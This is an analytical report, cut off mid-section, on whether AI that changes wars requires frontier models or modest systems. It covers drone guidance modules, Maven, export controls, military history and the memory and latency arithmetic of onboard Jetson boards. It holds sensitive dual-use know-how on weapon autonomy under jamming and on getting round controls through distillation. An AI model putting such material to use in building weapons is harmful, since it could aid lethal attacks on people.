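# Whether AI that changes wars needs frontier models or modest systems

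## What the question asks and what the terms mean

Military artificial intelligence is software that learns from data and does some of the work of war, such as finding targets, steering weapons, breaking into computer networks or writing propaganda. Some systems run on a chip inside an expendable drone, while others need data centres that only a few companies and states can afford. Analysts disagree about which systems matter in war, and so about how much a government or an armed group loses when it cannot get the best ones.

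Skynode S, a drone part sold by the company Auterion, is an example of a modest system. Its hardware and software turn a hand-flown attack drone into a guided one. According to the defence publisher Janes, an operator picks a target in the camera picture, the drone locks on, and it flies itself to the target with nobody at the controls, even where jamming has cut the radio link and satellite navigation. Ukrainian firms make similar modules, most of them smaller than a bar of soap, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The vision model in such a module only follows a shape from one video frame to the next.

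At the large end, a general model in a data centre helps a headquarters work through targets. US forces plan and order strikes on Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that shows drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Vision models label possible targets in the video, and Claude, a general model from Anthropic, lets analysts question the data in plain language. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast conversation between a former Pentagon official and a reporter who wrote a book on Maven, Bateman and Manson (2026) say the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find the targets.

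### The terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system general-purpose if it can perform many kinds of task, and narrow if it performs one task or a few very similar ones. The language model in Maven is general-purpose because it can discuss a battlefield report and search the rules on which intelligence may go to allies. Zvook, a Ukrainian listening network, is narrow. Each station has microphones, a curved acoustic mirror and a computer the size of a shoebox, and costs about $500. Its model distinguishes the sounds of drones and cruise missiles from those of cars, birds and people, and CSIS reports 1.6 percent false alarms. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the model.

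A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Claude was a frontier model in November 2024, when Palantir, which makes Maven's software, announced that it would bring Claude to classified US networks. That version would no longer count as one in December 2026.

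An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The DeepSeek models from China are the best-known military example. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, cites reports that China has used them in hospitals and soldier training, away from combat. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a developer cannot take back such a release, but adds that running and adapting the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise. That requirement matters a good deal for poor or besieged users.

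Onboard computing, or edge computing, means running a model on the drone or device itself, with no link to a data centre. The German-designed Vector reconnaissance drone, which flies in Ukraine, carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer for this purpose. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports a bench test in which a detector for aerial images processed 24 frames a second on the smallest Jetson Orin board and drew 11.4 watts, about as much as a household LED bulb.

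The frontier gap is the difference between the best models and those a given actor can use, measured in capability or in months. A Chinese unit with a downloaded DeepSeek model and a US headquarters with Claude are on opposite sides of such a gap. A lack of money or chips can cause a gap, but so can a dispute with a supplier, which can put even the world's richest military behind the frontier, at least for a while. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use", the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Claude within six months. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, admitted that the department had depended on a single vendor and could not easily start using another model inside classified systems.

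"Narrow" and "frontier" are not exact opposites. A language model small enough for a laptop is general-purpose but well behind the frontier, and a narrow system can be expensive and new. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about military AI go wrong when people don't say which system they mean. In their examples, a face-recognition service might misidentify people because of how they look, while a tool that transcribes and summarises Russian radio traffic might mishandle dialect. Criticism or praise of one system need not apply to another. A good result for a target-tracking module, for example, is little evidence of how well another model plans operations.

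### How a vision model and a language model differ

A vision model of the kind drones carry takes in a picture as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. It puts out a short list of boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and a score for how confident the match is. It repeats this for each new frame, twenty or more times a second. A language model takes in text, split into fragments about a word long, and puts out one fragment at a time until it has produced an answer, a plan or a computer program. Developers usually train or adapt a vision model on pictures of the things it must find. They train a language model on web pages, books, code and much else, which is why it can handle many different tasks.

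YOLO11, a widely used family of detectors, has models with under 3 million to about 57 million learned parameters, while the largest open-weight language models have a trillion or more. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes, or 125 times the memory of the 8-gigabyte board in the bench test above. Even detectors can be too demanding for such a board. In *SDG-Track* (2025), the smallest YOLO11 model slowed from about 121 frames a second to 24 when the images went from a standard small format to full high definition, and the largest ran out of memory.

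Smaller models can also be better for a single job. CSIS reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers team found several small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, much more accurate than one comprehensive model. This finding comes from operational experience, without published figures, and only covers vision models, so it does not show that a small detector beats a frontier model. The distinction between detectors and frontier models is also less firm than it was, since many general models now accept images as well as text.

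### Three meanings of "war-changing"

People who say that AI changes war may mean any of three things. They may mean that it improves the results of single engagements, for example by helping a drone hit a vehicle it would have missed or a hacker get into a server he couldn't otherwise have breached. They may mean that it changes how armies fight campaigns, for instance the pace of strikes or the number of staff a targeting cell needs. Or they may mean that it changes who wins.

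Much of the disagreement over frontier models comes from mixing these up. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) set aside "narrow applications like image recognition or late-phase targeting" and write about systems that plan, reason and coordinate. They grant that specialised models already change warfare, but think general ones may have the greatest potential to transform security. All four work for OpenAI, which sells frontier models, so their view calls for some caution. It is compatible with the view of a drone maker who finds a cheap chip good enough, because the drone maker is talking about hitting targets while they are talking about the balance of power between nations.

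A bigger model does not guarantee a bigger effect. Zvook is a cheap, narrow system, yet its alerts let Ukraine keep many radars switched off until they are needed, which hides them from Russian attack. That changes how Ukraine runs its air defence, well beyond a single engagement. By contrast, US forces had struck some 7,800 targets in Iran by late March 2026, but Bateman and Manson both warn against mistaking that for victory. Bateman recalls earlier wars in which the Pentagon put too much faith in body counts. Manson notes that Russia misjudged the will to fight, which no count of targets would have revealed.

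The evidence also gets weaker as the claim gets broader. A drone unit can estimate its hit rate fairly well by counting hits over hundreds of flights. But wars are few, and money, manpower, allies and morale all affect how they end, so nobody can isolate the contribution of one kind of software with much confidence.

### Three places where a frontier model could matter

A frontier model could run on the weapon, at headquarters, or in the workshop where engineers design and code narrow systems. The practical limits differ in each place.

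AI that runs on the weapon itself has to fit the device's weight, power and memory limits, and jamming may cut any link to a larger computer. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a survey of Russian and Ukrainian efforts, lists navigation without satellites, target locking and final-approach guidance among the things small models can do under those limits. But a person generally still has to identify the target, and engineers have to adapt the model when conditions change.

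Headquarters have mains power, racks of computers and more time. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* quotes one participant as saying that storage and computing hardly constrain AI at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story." Hacking units and propaganda offices belong with headquarters because they too work at desks with a network connection. Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) describes firms that sell models to the Pentagon that are meant to keep working after an enemy cuts the link to the cloud. Their business depends on finding fault with the big general models, but reliance on a connection is a real weakness. Palantir's Titan, a truck with its own computers for AI targeting, is another attempt to get around it.

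The use of frontier models in the workshop is the easiest to overlook. A frontier model could write a drone's guidance code, label thousands of training pictures, or produce outputs used to train a smaller model, a method called distillation. None of this needs a link to the battlefield, and the finished drone would carry no trace of it. CSIS thinks it possible that Anthropic's coding tools help to write Maven's own software, though neither the government nor its contractors have said so. A small model on a captured drone therefore does not prove that frontier models played no part in making it. An older model might also have been good enough at a headquarters that uses Claude.

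### Who needs the answer

Desperate actors have the most at stake: governments that are losing a war, states under sanctions, besieged forces and insurgents. They lack different things. A losing government may have engineers and allies but too few soldiers. A sanctioned state may have money and factories but no legal way to buy the best chips or models. Sanctions don't keep out all foreign technology, however. Russia's V2U attack drone picks out targets with a Chinese minicomputer and a Jetson Orin processor that Nvidia developed in the United States, according to C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine Reveals AI-Guided Russian Drone Built with Foreign Components*. A besieged force may lose its power and its connection to the outside. Insurgents may have little beyond laptops, commercial drones and whatever they can download.

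If modest systems are enough, these actors should spend on chips, cameras, training images and drone pilots, and don't need to worry much about access to the newest model. If frontier models are decisive, they need to get access through a patron, a smuggling route or a stolen account.

The question also matters to governments that want to deny others AI. Restricting access to frontier models makes sense only if those models are needed to change wars, and it may not work even then. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, points out that export controls on hardware do not stop a rival from distilling a closed model, which requires only the model's outputs. Pruet and colleagues warn that most nations risk "military irrelevancy" if reaching the important capabilities takes far more resources than anyone has yet invested, and that small groups could develop military capabilities that destabilise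 whole regions if it takes very little.

### The two claims

The frontier claim is that the uses of AI that matter in war need frontier models. In *The Military Needs Frontier Models*, Szewczyk (2025), a US Army captain, argues that large models handle complexity and retain context better than small ones, and he warns against "good enough" AI where failure has serious consequences. To be falsifiable, the claim has to mean roughly that, for a given use, an actor without frontier models either cannot do the task or does it so much worse that it changes the outcome of the engagement, campaign or war. Repeated cases of actors without frontier models getting about the same results with narrow, older or open-weight systems would count heavily against it.

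The rival claim is that such modest systems deliver most of the military benefit, so a weak actor loses little by lacking frontier models. The claim would be false for any use that works only with models the weak actor cannot obtain. It would also be false for any use that stops working once the opponent has a better model, because the benefit then depends on how the two sides' models compare, not on reaching a fixed capability threshold. The workshop illustrates a third way the claim could fail. If the development of the cheap drone software depends on frontier models, an actor without them could fly drones with copied software for a time but might not keep up as the enemy adapts.

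One claim could hold for some uses of AI, such as drone guidance, and the other for different uses, such as hacking. The length of the war also matters. An actor who gets each model a year late may suffer badly in a six-week campaign but much less in a four-year war.

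## Arguments from theory and military history

Both camps argue mostly from theory and from the history of older technologies. That history includes examples that support each side, so the answer depends largely on which examples AI resembles.

### General technologies and deeper planning

Broad technologies have often done more than particular weapons to shift power between nations, and OpenAI's case for frontier models begins with this point. Pruet and colleagues cite the marine chronometer, which let European navies determine their longitude and reach countries that had been safe from them, and the telegraph, which let commanders direct distant forces almost instantly. They also mention steamships and quinine, which extended the reach of European armies.

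These examples are better evidence for the importance of general technologies than for the need to have the newest version. An ageing steamship was still a great advantage against a kingdom that had none. The frontier claim requires AI to differ from steam in some way that makes last year's version much less useful than this year's.

Pruet and colleagues give two reasons why AI that changes wars might need frontier models. First, AI could speed up science. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so the submarines that carry nuclear missiles become much easier to find. Second, models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at about the same time, so the first group to pass one important threshold would probably be the first to pass many. An actor with an older model would then face weapons that it couldn't have designed. The submarine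 case is a thought experiment, though, and a discovery still has to become a sensor that a navy can build and install.

The other reason is that some plans look good for several steps before turning out badly, as when a chess player takes a pawn and loses the queen five moves later. Suppose a trap is visible only to someone who looks at least eight decisions ahead. A side whose model reliably looks ten ahead can set the trap, and an opponent whose model looks six ahead will walk into it. If the opponent's model looks nine ahead, the trap fails. A modest difference between two models could therefore decide a contest or make no difference, depending on how far ahead the trap lies. Pruet and colleagues suggest rearranging supply lines as a real example.

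But war is less orderly than chess. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that a general can choose between attack routes by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of computing will predict the result. He also thinks long forecasts fail more from lack of information than from lack of intelligence. If he is right, planning further ahead helps most where both sides know the facts fairly well, as in moving one's own supplies, and least in predicting what an enemy will do next month.

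Szewczyk's more practical argument assumes that the greater scale and reasoning ability of frontier models carry over to cyber defence and operational planning. Defense One's 2024 article *Is 'Big AI' beating 'small AI'* quotes Berkeley researchers who say that small models built for a specific task very commonly do better at it than large general ones. That is a good reply for recurring jobs, such as spotting vehicles in satellite pictures, because developers can collect thousands of examples. Szewczyk's argument is stronger for campaign planning, because nobody has thousands of examples of successful plans.

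### The decisive-weapon argument

A more dramatic argument is that only the most advanced AI could produce a weapon that settles a conflict. It usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In testimony from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked US senators to imagine a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. Such a model might give a state what Mitre calls a "wonder weapon" by finding so many flaws in an enemy's networks that a single cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind.

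Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go further in *Superintelligence Strategy*, arguing that AI far better than humans at nearly everything would speed up all later military invention. Such AI might first allow a state to subdue its rivals without touching their nuclear deterrents, for instance by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon. If it could also find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or stop every incoming missile, it would give that state what they call a "strategic monopoly".

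For this to happen, the leader's capability would have to jump well beyond that of its rivals, and the leader would have to build and use the weapon before they copied it, found a counter or sabotaged the project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to try sabotage, and much of their paper is about how that threat might deter a bid for dominance. Their historical comparison with the conquistadors and the Aztecs is weaker than it looks. Steel and horses helped Cortés take the Aztec capital in 1521, but he also had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox had already ravaged the city.

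Fearon makes the best case against the idea that AI could produce a decisive weapon. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and buried warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its odds of success. The defender can add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or hide weapons abroad, mostly without advanced AI. Fearon also notes that even a brilliantly designed drone swarm has to be built in factories, and that armed forces must make thousands of small decisions before they can use it.

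Fearon's argument applies mostly to states with nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its warheads make an invasion very unlikely whatever AI the invader has. Insurgents and Ukraine have no such protection. Fearon accepts that whoever first exploits advanced AI on the battlefield may take territory from opponents without nuclear weapons, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He does not consider this very new in military history.

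Some of the people in this debate have money or careers tied to its outcome. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, also funds Bumblebee attack drones for Ukraine, so he has backed both the most ambitious vision of military AI and one of the more modest ones. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which sold data services to AI developers and the Pentagon. RAND's work on AGI receives gifts from several philanthropic funders, though RAND does not allow them to influence its findings. RAND also helped commission Fearon's sceptical chapter.

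### Adoption over invention

Mitre concedes that, judging by the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology matters more than being first to a breakthrough. He takes this from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains the spread of a military innovation by how much money it takes and how much a force has to change its organisation, such as its training, career paths and ways of fighting.

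In his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz tested the theory on cases that a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly describes. Carrier warfare is costly and hard to organise, so instead of adopting it, most navies bought submarines and missiles that could sink carriers. Suicide bombing costs little, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it. Unlike al-Qaeda, they were older groups with established methods. Britain's launch of the dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed all earlier ones, eventually helped Germany catch up because Germany had a smaller old fleet to replace.

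The carrier case suggests that a weak actor may do better to counter an expensive system than to copy it. The dreadnought case suggests that an actor with little to unlearn can gain from a new technology even if somebody else invented it. Neither case shows that a cheap system works as well as an expensive one, and nuclear weapons count against that idea, since they were enormously expensive and transformed the position of the states that paid for them.

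In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, critics also object that Horowitz uses the age of terrorist groups to measure their organisational flexibility, and argue that size would be a better guide. The measure matters because, unless analysts can assess flexibility beforehand, they can blame any failure to adopt an innovation on rigidity after the event, and the theory predicts very little.

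Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to the combustion engine and electricity, which improved many weapons without being weapons themselves. He was writing mainly about advanced narrow systems, before large language models. Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a similar argument. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, summarises Ding's view as being that a state gains a transformative military advantage by spreading a technology widely, not just by inventing it. Ding's best-known historical case is the late nineteenth century, when Germany excelled at science-based industries such as chemicals but the United States became the leading economy. In his account, America had many more ordinary engineers who could apply new machine-making methods across its factories.

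The American military can be slow to change. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, recounts that the US Army began to develop a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. He expects a total war against an equal opponent to remove most obstacles to change, because leaders and soldiers would accept changes that they resist in peacetime. Desperate actors are already willing to accept such changes. But building factories and making spare parts takes time even when the need is urgent, and a short war may leave no time to retrain.

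In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, doubts that slow civilian adoption is a good guide to how armies will behave. He argues that commanders fear falling behind an enemy, while taxpayers and civilians bear much of the burden of failures. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Few businesses would spread that much money across four suppliers. Sullivan's argument weakens the claim that rich states will waste their lead. He adds that secrecy makes military AI hard to check, so rapid adoption is poor evidence that a system works.

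The case from adoption has a further gap. Horowitz and Ding explain who makes good use of a technology that is within reach, but an army can't adopt a model it can't get. Their work counts against the frontier claim only where older or open models already do the job. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, comes close to Horowitz and Ding's position when he says that a feast is useless to someone whose "jaw is wired shut", but that also leaves open whether an army can get the technology in the first place.

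### Does constraint help?

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article in a US Army War College journal, makes a bolder claim for modest systems, arguing that shortages pushed Russia towards choices that work better in combat than those of richer Western forces. Ruzic compares three ways of acquiring military AI. Western governments test at length, insist on oversight and typically take five to ten years to field a weapon. Russia puts rougher systems into battle and improves them in weeks or months. China, in his account, combines commercial technology and state direction with rapid trials. He admits that his evidence on China is indirect, and he treats Ukraine separately because its wartime methods depend on a threat to its existence.

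Ruzic's main case is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and costs $30,000 to $35,000. Its makers worked under sanctions and used smuggled Nvidia modules. Trackers of public footage counted about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024. Ruzic compares a $30 million Reaper aircraft that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, with a $30,000 drone that destroys one. The comparison favors the drone because it assumes that every drone hits. At the hit rate Russia claims, 77.7 percent, each target would cost about $39,000. If nine drones in ten missed, each would cost $300,000, the same as with the Reaper. Ruzic leaves out the cost of the scout aircraft and crews that find the Lancet's targets, but also that of the Reaper's missiles and operation.

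The Lancet is good evidence that a sanctioned state can field useful weapons without frontier models, but it doesn't show that sanctions helped. Ruzic says that scarcity can damage a force when it cuts off critical technologies or talent, and the smuggled modules suggest that Russia wanted better parts than it could make. The strikes also don't show how much of the success came from AI rather than from pilots, scouts and the warhead. Russia had not won by the end of the period the trackers covered. Ruzic's prediction that the United States would lose wars because it adapted too slowly, not because its algorithms were inferior, goes well beyond this evidence.

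Some advocates of modest systems have something to sell, too. Ruzic advises European defence ministries on AI. Pete Warden, who ran a company that builds AI into small devices, told Defense One in the 2024 article that models for tracking drones were "now good enough" and that the hard part was fitting them into larger systems. Defense One (2026) reported in March that Smack Technologies, which trains models on combat data, had raised $32 million to build a "frontier lab for national security". The word "frontier" is apparently useful for selling specialised AI as well.

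### Germany's V-weapons

Germany in 1944 is the classic example of a losing side that put its hopes in advanced weapons. The V-1 was a cheap flying bomb steered by a simple autopilot. The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, and it fell faster than sound, so nobody could hear it coming or shoot it down. Hitler hoped these weapons would break British morale and turn the war in Germany's favor.

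They did neither. Germany launched about 10,000 V-1s at England from June 1944, killing some 6,000 people in Britain. It fired more than 3,000 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp, killing about 2,700 people in Britain and many more in Belgium. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that the V-2 programme cost about two billion marks, or half a billion dollars then. That was a quarter of what the United States spent on the atomic bomb, though Germany's economy was much smaller. The official US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the resources used on the V-weapons could have produced 24,000 fighter aircraft. Thousands of concentration-camp prisoners died building the V-2, probably more than its explosions killed.

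The two weapons failed for different reasons. The V-2 was so advanced that no defence could stop it, but this lead was of little use because the missile could hardly be aimed at anything smaller than a city, and each one carried only about a tonne of explosive. The V-1 was cheap and did quite well for its price, partly because the Allies dropped so many bombs on its launch sites. But it lost much of its effect within three months, as British and American crews combined radar-aimed guns with shells that exploded near a target. By late August 1944 they were stopping most of the V-1s.

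The analogy with Germany's rockets shows that advanced technology isn't necessarily decisive, and that a desperate government can divert money from better uses. It supports little more than that. Germany had to build every rocket, whereas copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and one model can help with many kinds of work. Germany was also losing so badly by mid-1944 that perhaps no conventional weapon could have saved it. The atomic bomb, developed during the same war, shows that a very advanced weapon can matter enormously, although the side that built it was the richest and was winning.

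### Thresholds and relative advantage

A simple model shows how both camps can be right about different uses. Let F(t) be the capability of the world's best AI at time t, and A(t) the capability of the best AI available to a particular actor. If that actor's models trail the frontier by L months, then A(t) = F(t − L). A use of AI works for that actor once A(t) reaches the threshold T for that use.

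Suppose the frontier starts at zero and gains one point a month, the threshold for a capability is 24 points, and one actor trails the frontier by 12 months. An actor at the frontier can use the capability from month 24, and the trailing actor can use it a year later, from month 36. Further progress at the frontier after that does not affect whether the capability works.

Now suppose the opponent's countermeasures raise the threshold by half a point every month. The frontier actor has to wait until month 48 and the trailing actor until month 72, so the same 12-month lag in models becomes a 24-month lag on the battlefield.

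| Month | Frontier capability, F | Trailing capability, A | Fixed threshold | Rising threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 36 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 42 |
| 48 | 48 | 36 | 24 | 48 |
| 72 | 72 | 60 | 24 | 60 |

In general, if the frontier gains g points a month and the threshold rises by r, the delay is gL/(g − r) months, which becomes very long as r approaches g. If countermeasures improve faster than AI does, even the leader will never reach a use that is out of reach now, and uses that work today will eventually stop working.

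Guiding a drone to a vehicle is mostly a threshold use. A truck looks much the same from one year to the next, and a tracker that can hold it in view will keep doing so whatever models the enemy has. Detectors are also freely available, so L may be close to zero for this task even for an actor far behind in language models. The enemy can still raise the threshold by jamming, which leaves the drone to do more by itself, or by using good decoys, which force it to distinguish a wooden gun from a real one. But an actor can sometimes answer a countermeasure without better AI. Steckler describes how a growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect.

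Breaking into a network is different if its defenders use frontier AI. They can search their own software with the best model and patch the flaws they find, so the attacker's chances depend largely on the gap, F − A. In the example, the gap is 12 points in both month 36 and month 72. By month 72 the attacker's model is far better than the frontier model of month 36, but the defender's model has improved as much, so waiting has not helped the attacker. However, many organisations are slow to install patches. Hacking an old server that nobody maintains is again a threshold use, and a trailing model may be enough.

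US Cyber Command acts as if the gap between frontier and modest systems matters. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command wants the strongest models it can get, whatever their country of origin, and is building systems that let it switch between them. The preference of such an important buyer is some evidence that the gap matters, but a military command would have reason to ask for the best models even if weaker ones were enough.

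The model simplifies a lot. An actor may be level with the frontier at recognising vehicles but a year behind at hacking, so L and T need separate values for each use. Good software around an AI model can also raise A without any change to the AI model itself. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites reports that recent open-weight models, given the right software, come close to the late-2025 frontier as coding assistants and run on ordinary home hardware.

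Finally, an actor needs time to put a model into service. If adoption takes D months, its forces fight with F(t − L − D). Ruzic gives five years for a fast Western weapons programme and 18 months for a slow cycle of adaptation by its adversaries. On those figures, a sanctioned state whose models trail by a year would field AI 30 months behind the frontier, while its richer opponent's would be 60 months behind. But the Pentagon is much quicker with software on office computers. According to Sullivan, by March 2026 it had given frontier tools to millions of staff, less than a year after signing the contracts. A poorer side therefore has a better chance of overtaking the Pentagon in drones than in hacking or staff work.

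## Engineering estimates of what a drone can carry

A small drone can carry only so much, so heavier chips and batteries leave less weight for the camera and warhead or shorten the flight. A faster chip usually draws more power, which requires a larger battery, and gives off more heat, which may require a heavier cooling plate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the batteries for the most powerful chips are too heavy for small drones, and that chips designed for onboard use do orders of magnitude fewer calculations. Heat can also make response times erratic. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop on civilian drones, says that chips change speed under thermal stress and that the resulting delays tend to come when a drone has the least margin for error.

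A drone could avoid most of this by sending its video to a larger computer by radio, but an enemy can drown out the signal with noise on the same frequencies. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations because of jamming, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites. One sponsor of that report, Latent AI, sells software for running models on small devices, but the advice fits what Steckler describes in Ukraine. Some units there even reduce the resolution of their video to make their drones harder to detect, which would also give a distant model less detail to analyse. The fibre-optic cables that some drones trail could in principle connect them to a computer of any size, but a drone has to carry its cable and can fly no further than the cable reaches.

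### The memory arithmetic

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the device's working memory. The space it needs is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The number of bits sets how precisely the computer stores each parameter. Developers often train models at 16 bits and then round the parameters to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values for each and makes the model somewhat less accurate. A small detector with 2.5 million parameters takes up 5 megabytes at 16 bits. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, and one with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, or 100,000 times as much as the detector.

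Russian and Ukrainian forces both use Jetson modules on their drones, so these modules are a useful reference point. The memory and power figures below come from Nvidia's specifications, and the last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Jetson module | Memory | Power | Share of memory filled by 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | Modules needed to hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
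| Orin Nano 4GB | 4 GB | 7–25 W | 100% | 125 |
| Orin Nano 8GB | 8 GB | 7–25 W | 50% | 63 |
| Orin NX 16GB | 16 GB | 10–40 W | 25% | 32 |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 15–60 W | 6% | 8 |
| Thor T5000 | 128 GB | 40–130 W | 3% | 4 |

The detector would take up about 0.1% of the smallest module's memory. The 8-billion-parameter model would not fit on that module in practice, because the operating system, the camera images and the model's working data also need memory. It does fit on the 8-gigabyte version. Nvidia sells a developer kit with that much memory for $249 and gives 8 billion parameters as the kit's upper limit.

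No small drone can carry a trillion-parameter model, so it needs a different, much smaller one. Four of the largest modules together could draw 520 watts, compared with 11.4 watts for the board in the bench test described earlier. Heavier rounding wouldn't solve the problem, because fitting a trillion parameters into 8 gigabytes would leave only about a sixteenth of a bit for each.

The next boards won't do much to change this either. The Orin Nano 2, which Nvidia (2026) expects to sell from the first half of 2027, is twice as fast as its predecessor but still has 8 gigabytes of memory. Two new modules in the Thor line, due in early 2027, have 32 and 16 gigabytes, and Nvidia presents the larger one partly as a way to save money while memory is expensive. *NVIDIA Discontinues Older Jetson Modules With LPDDR4 Memory* (Wccftech, 2026) reports that the memory shortage has already affected older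 boards, some of which Nvidia is phasing out. For the next year or so, any big improvement in what a cheap drone can run will probably have to come from better small models.

### Response time

A model that fits in memory may still run too slowly. A language model normally has to fetch its parameters from memory again for every token, the fragment of text it produces at each step. Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* explains that these transfers usually limit speed more than computing power does. The 8-gigabyte Orin Nano moves about 102 gigabytes a second, so a 4-gigabyte model could produce at most about 25 tokens a second on it. Real speeds are lower. Nvidia reports 9 tokens a second for a 9-billion-parameter model on this class of board.

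Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second and its language model needs 100 tokens of reasoning to reach an answer. At 9 tokens a second, that takes about 11 seconds, in which the drone flies about 220 metres. A detector running at 24 frames a second gives a new result before the drone has flown a metre. Nvidia says the Orin Nano 2 will run a compact language model at more than 20 tokens a second, which would cut the distance to under 100 metres. That is still much too slow for steering into a moving vehicle, but it might be fast enough for a reconnaissance drone that circles a village and reports anything unusual.

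Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster. They still need memory for all of them.

### How much worse a small detector is

Steckler writes that the best object detectors available for onboard devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. One of his sources is a review of the YOLO detectors, and its updated edition, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), shows a gap of the same size. In its preliminary scores for the newest family, YOLO27, the smallest model scores 42.3 on a standard test, 30 percent lower than the large model's 60.4.

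The 30 percent drop was measured on everyday photographs, and the score depends partly on how tightly the detector draws its boxes, so it doesn't mean that a drone misses 30 percent more vehicles. Tight boxes may hardly matter to a drone closing on a truck, but they matter more when the target is a few pixels wide. Both models in the comparison are narrow detectors, so the test doesn't show how a frontier model would do. An army could recover the lost accuracy by fitting a heavier, more expensive board and running the larger detector, without access to a frontier model.

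Steckler adds that the kind of detectors drones usually carry have more or less stopped improving on the leading tests. If so, an actor with last year's detector loses very little, which supports the case for modest systems.

### What a general model might add

Detectors handle set categories of equipment reasonably well, but many situations in war don't fit a list of categories. Steckler's examples are telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one, a combatant from a civilian, and a friend from an enemy. A detector trained to find trucks may put the same box around a burnt-out truck as around a loaded one, and the drone is then wasted on a wreck. A general model that accepts images might detect the missing wheels, or use a report that another drone hit the same truck an hour ago.

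Developers could instead train a small model to recognise wrecks, which is likely to work because there are plenty of wrecks to photograph. This approach works much less well for things nobody expected, such as a new kind of decoy, a captured vehicle being used by its captors, or a group of soldiers trying to surrender. The case for general models on drones rests mostly on these unexpected situations, and it is hard to test because testers can only include situations that somebody has thought of.

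Self-driving cars show how difficult it is to handle unexpected situations. Waymo's cars carry far more sensors and computing power than a small drone could lift, and they keep to roads the company has checked beforehand. Yet Steckler points out that Waymo still employs people to advise the cars remotely when they get into difficulty. A drone cannot get this help when its link is jammed. He also finds that systems combining vision with language-based reasoning have rarely been used outside simulations and demonstrations.

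### Vision is the weak point of general models

General models would be more useful on drones if their vision were as good as their calculation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. For the strictest score, a model has to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

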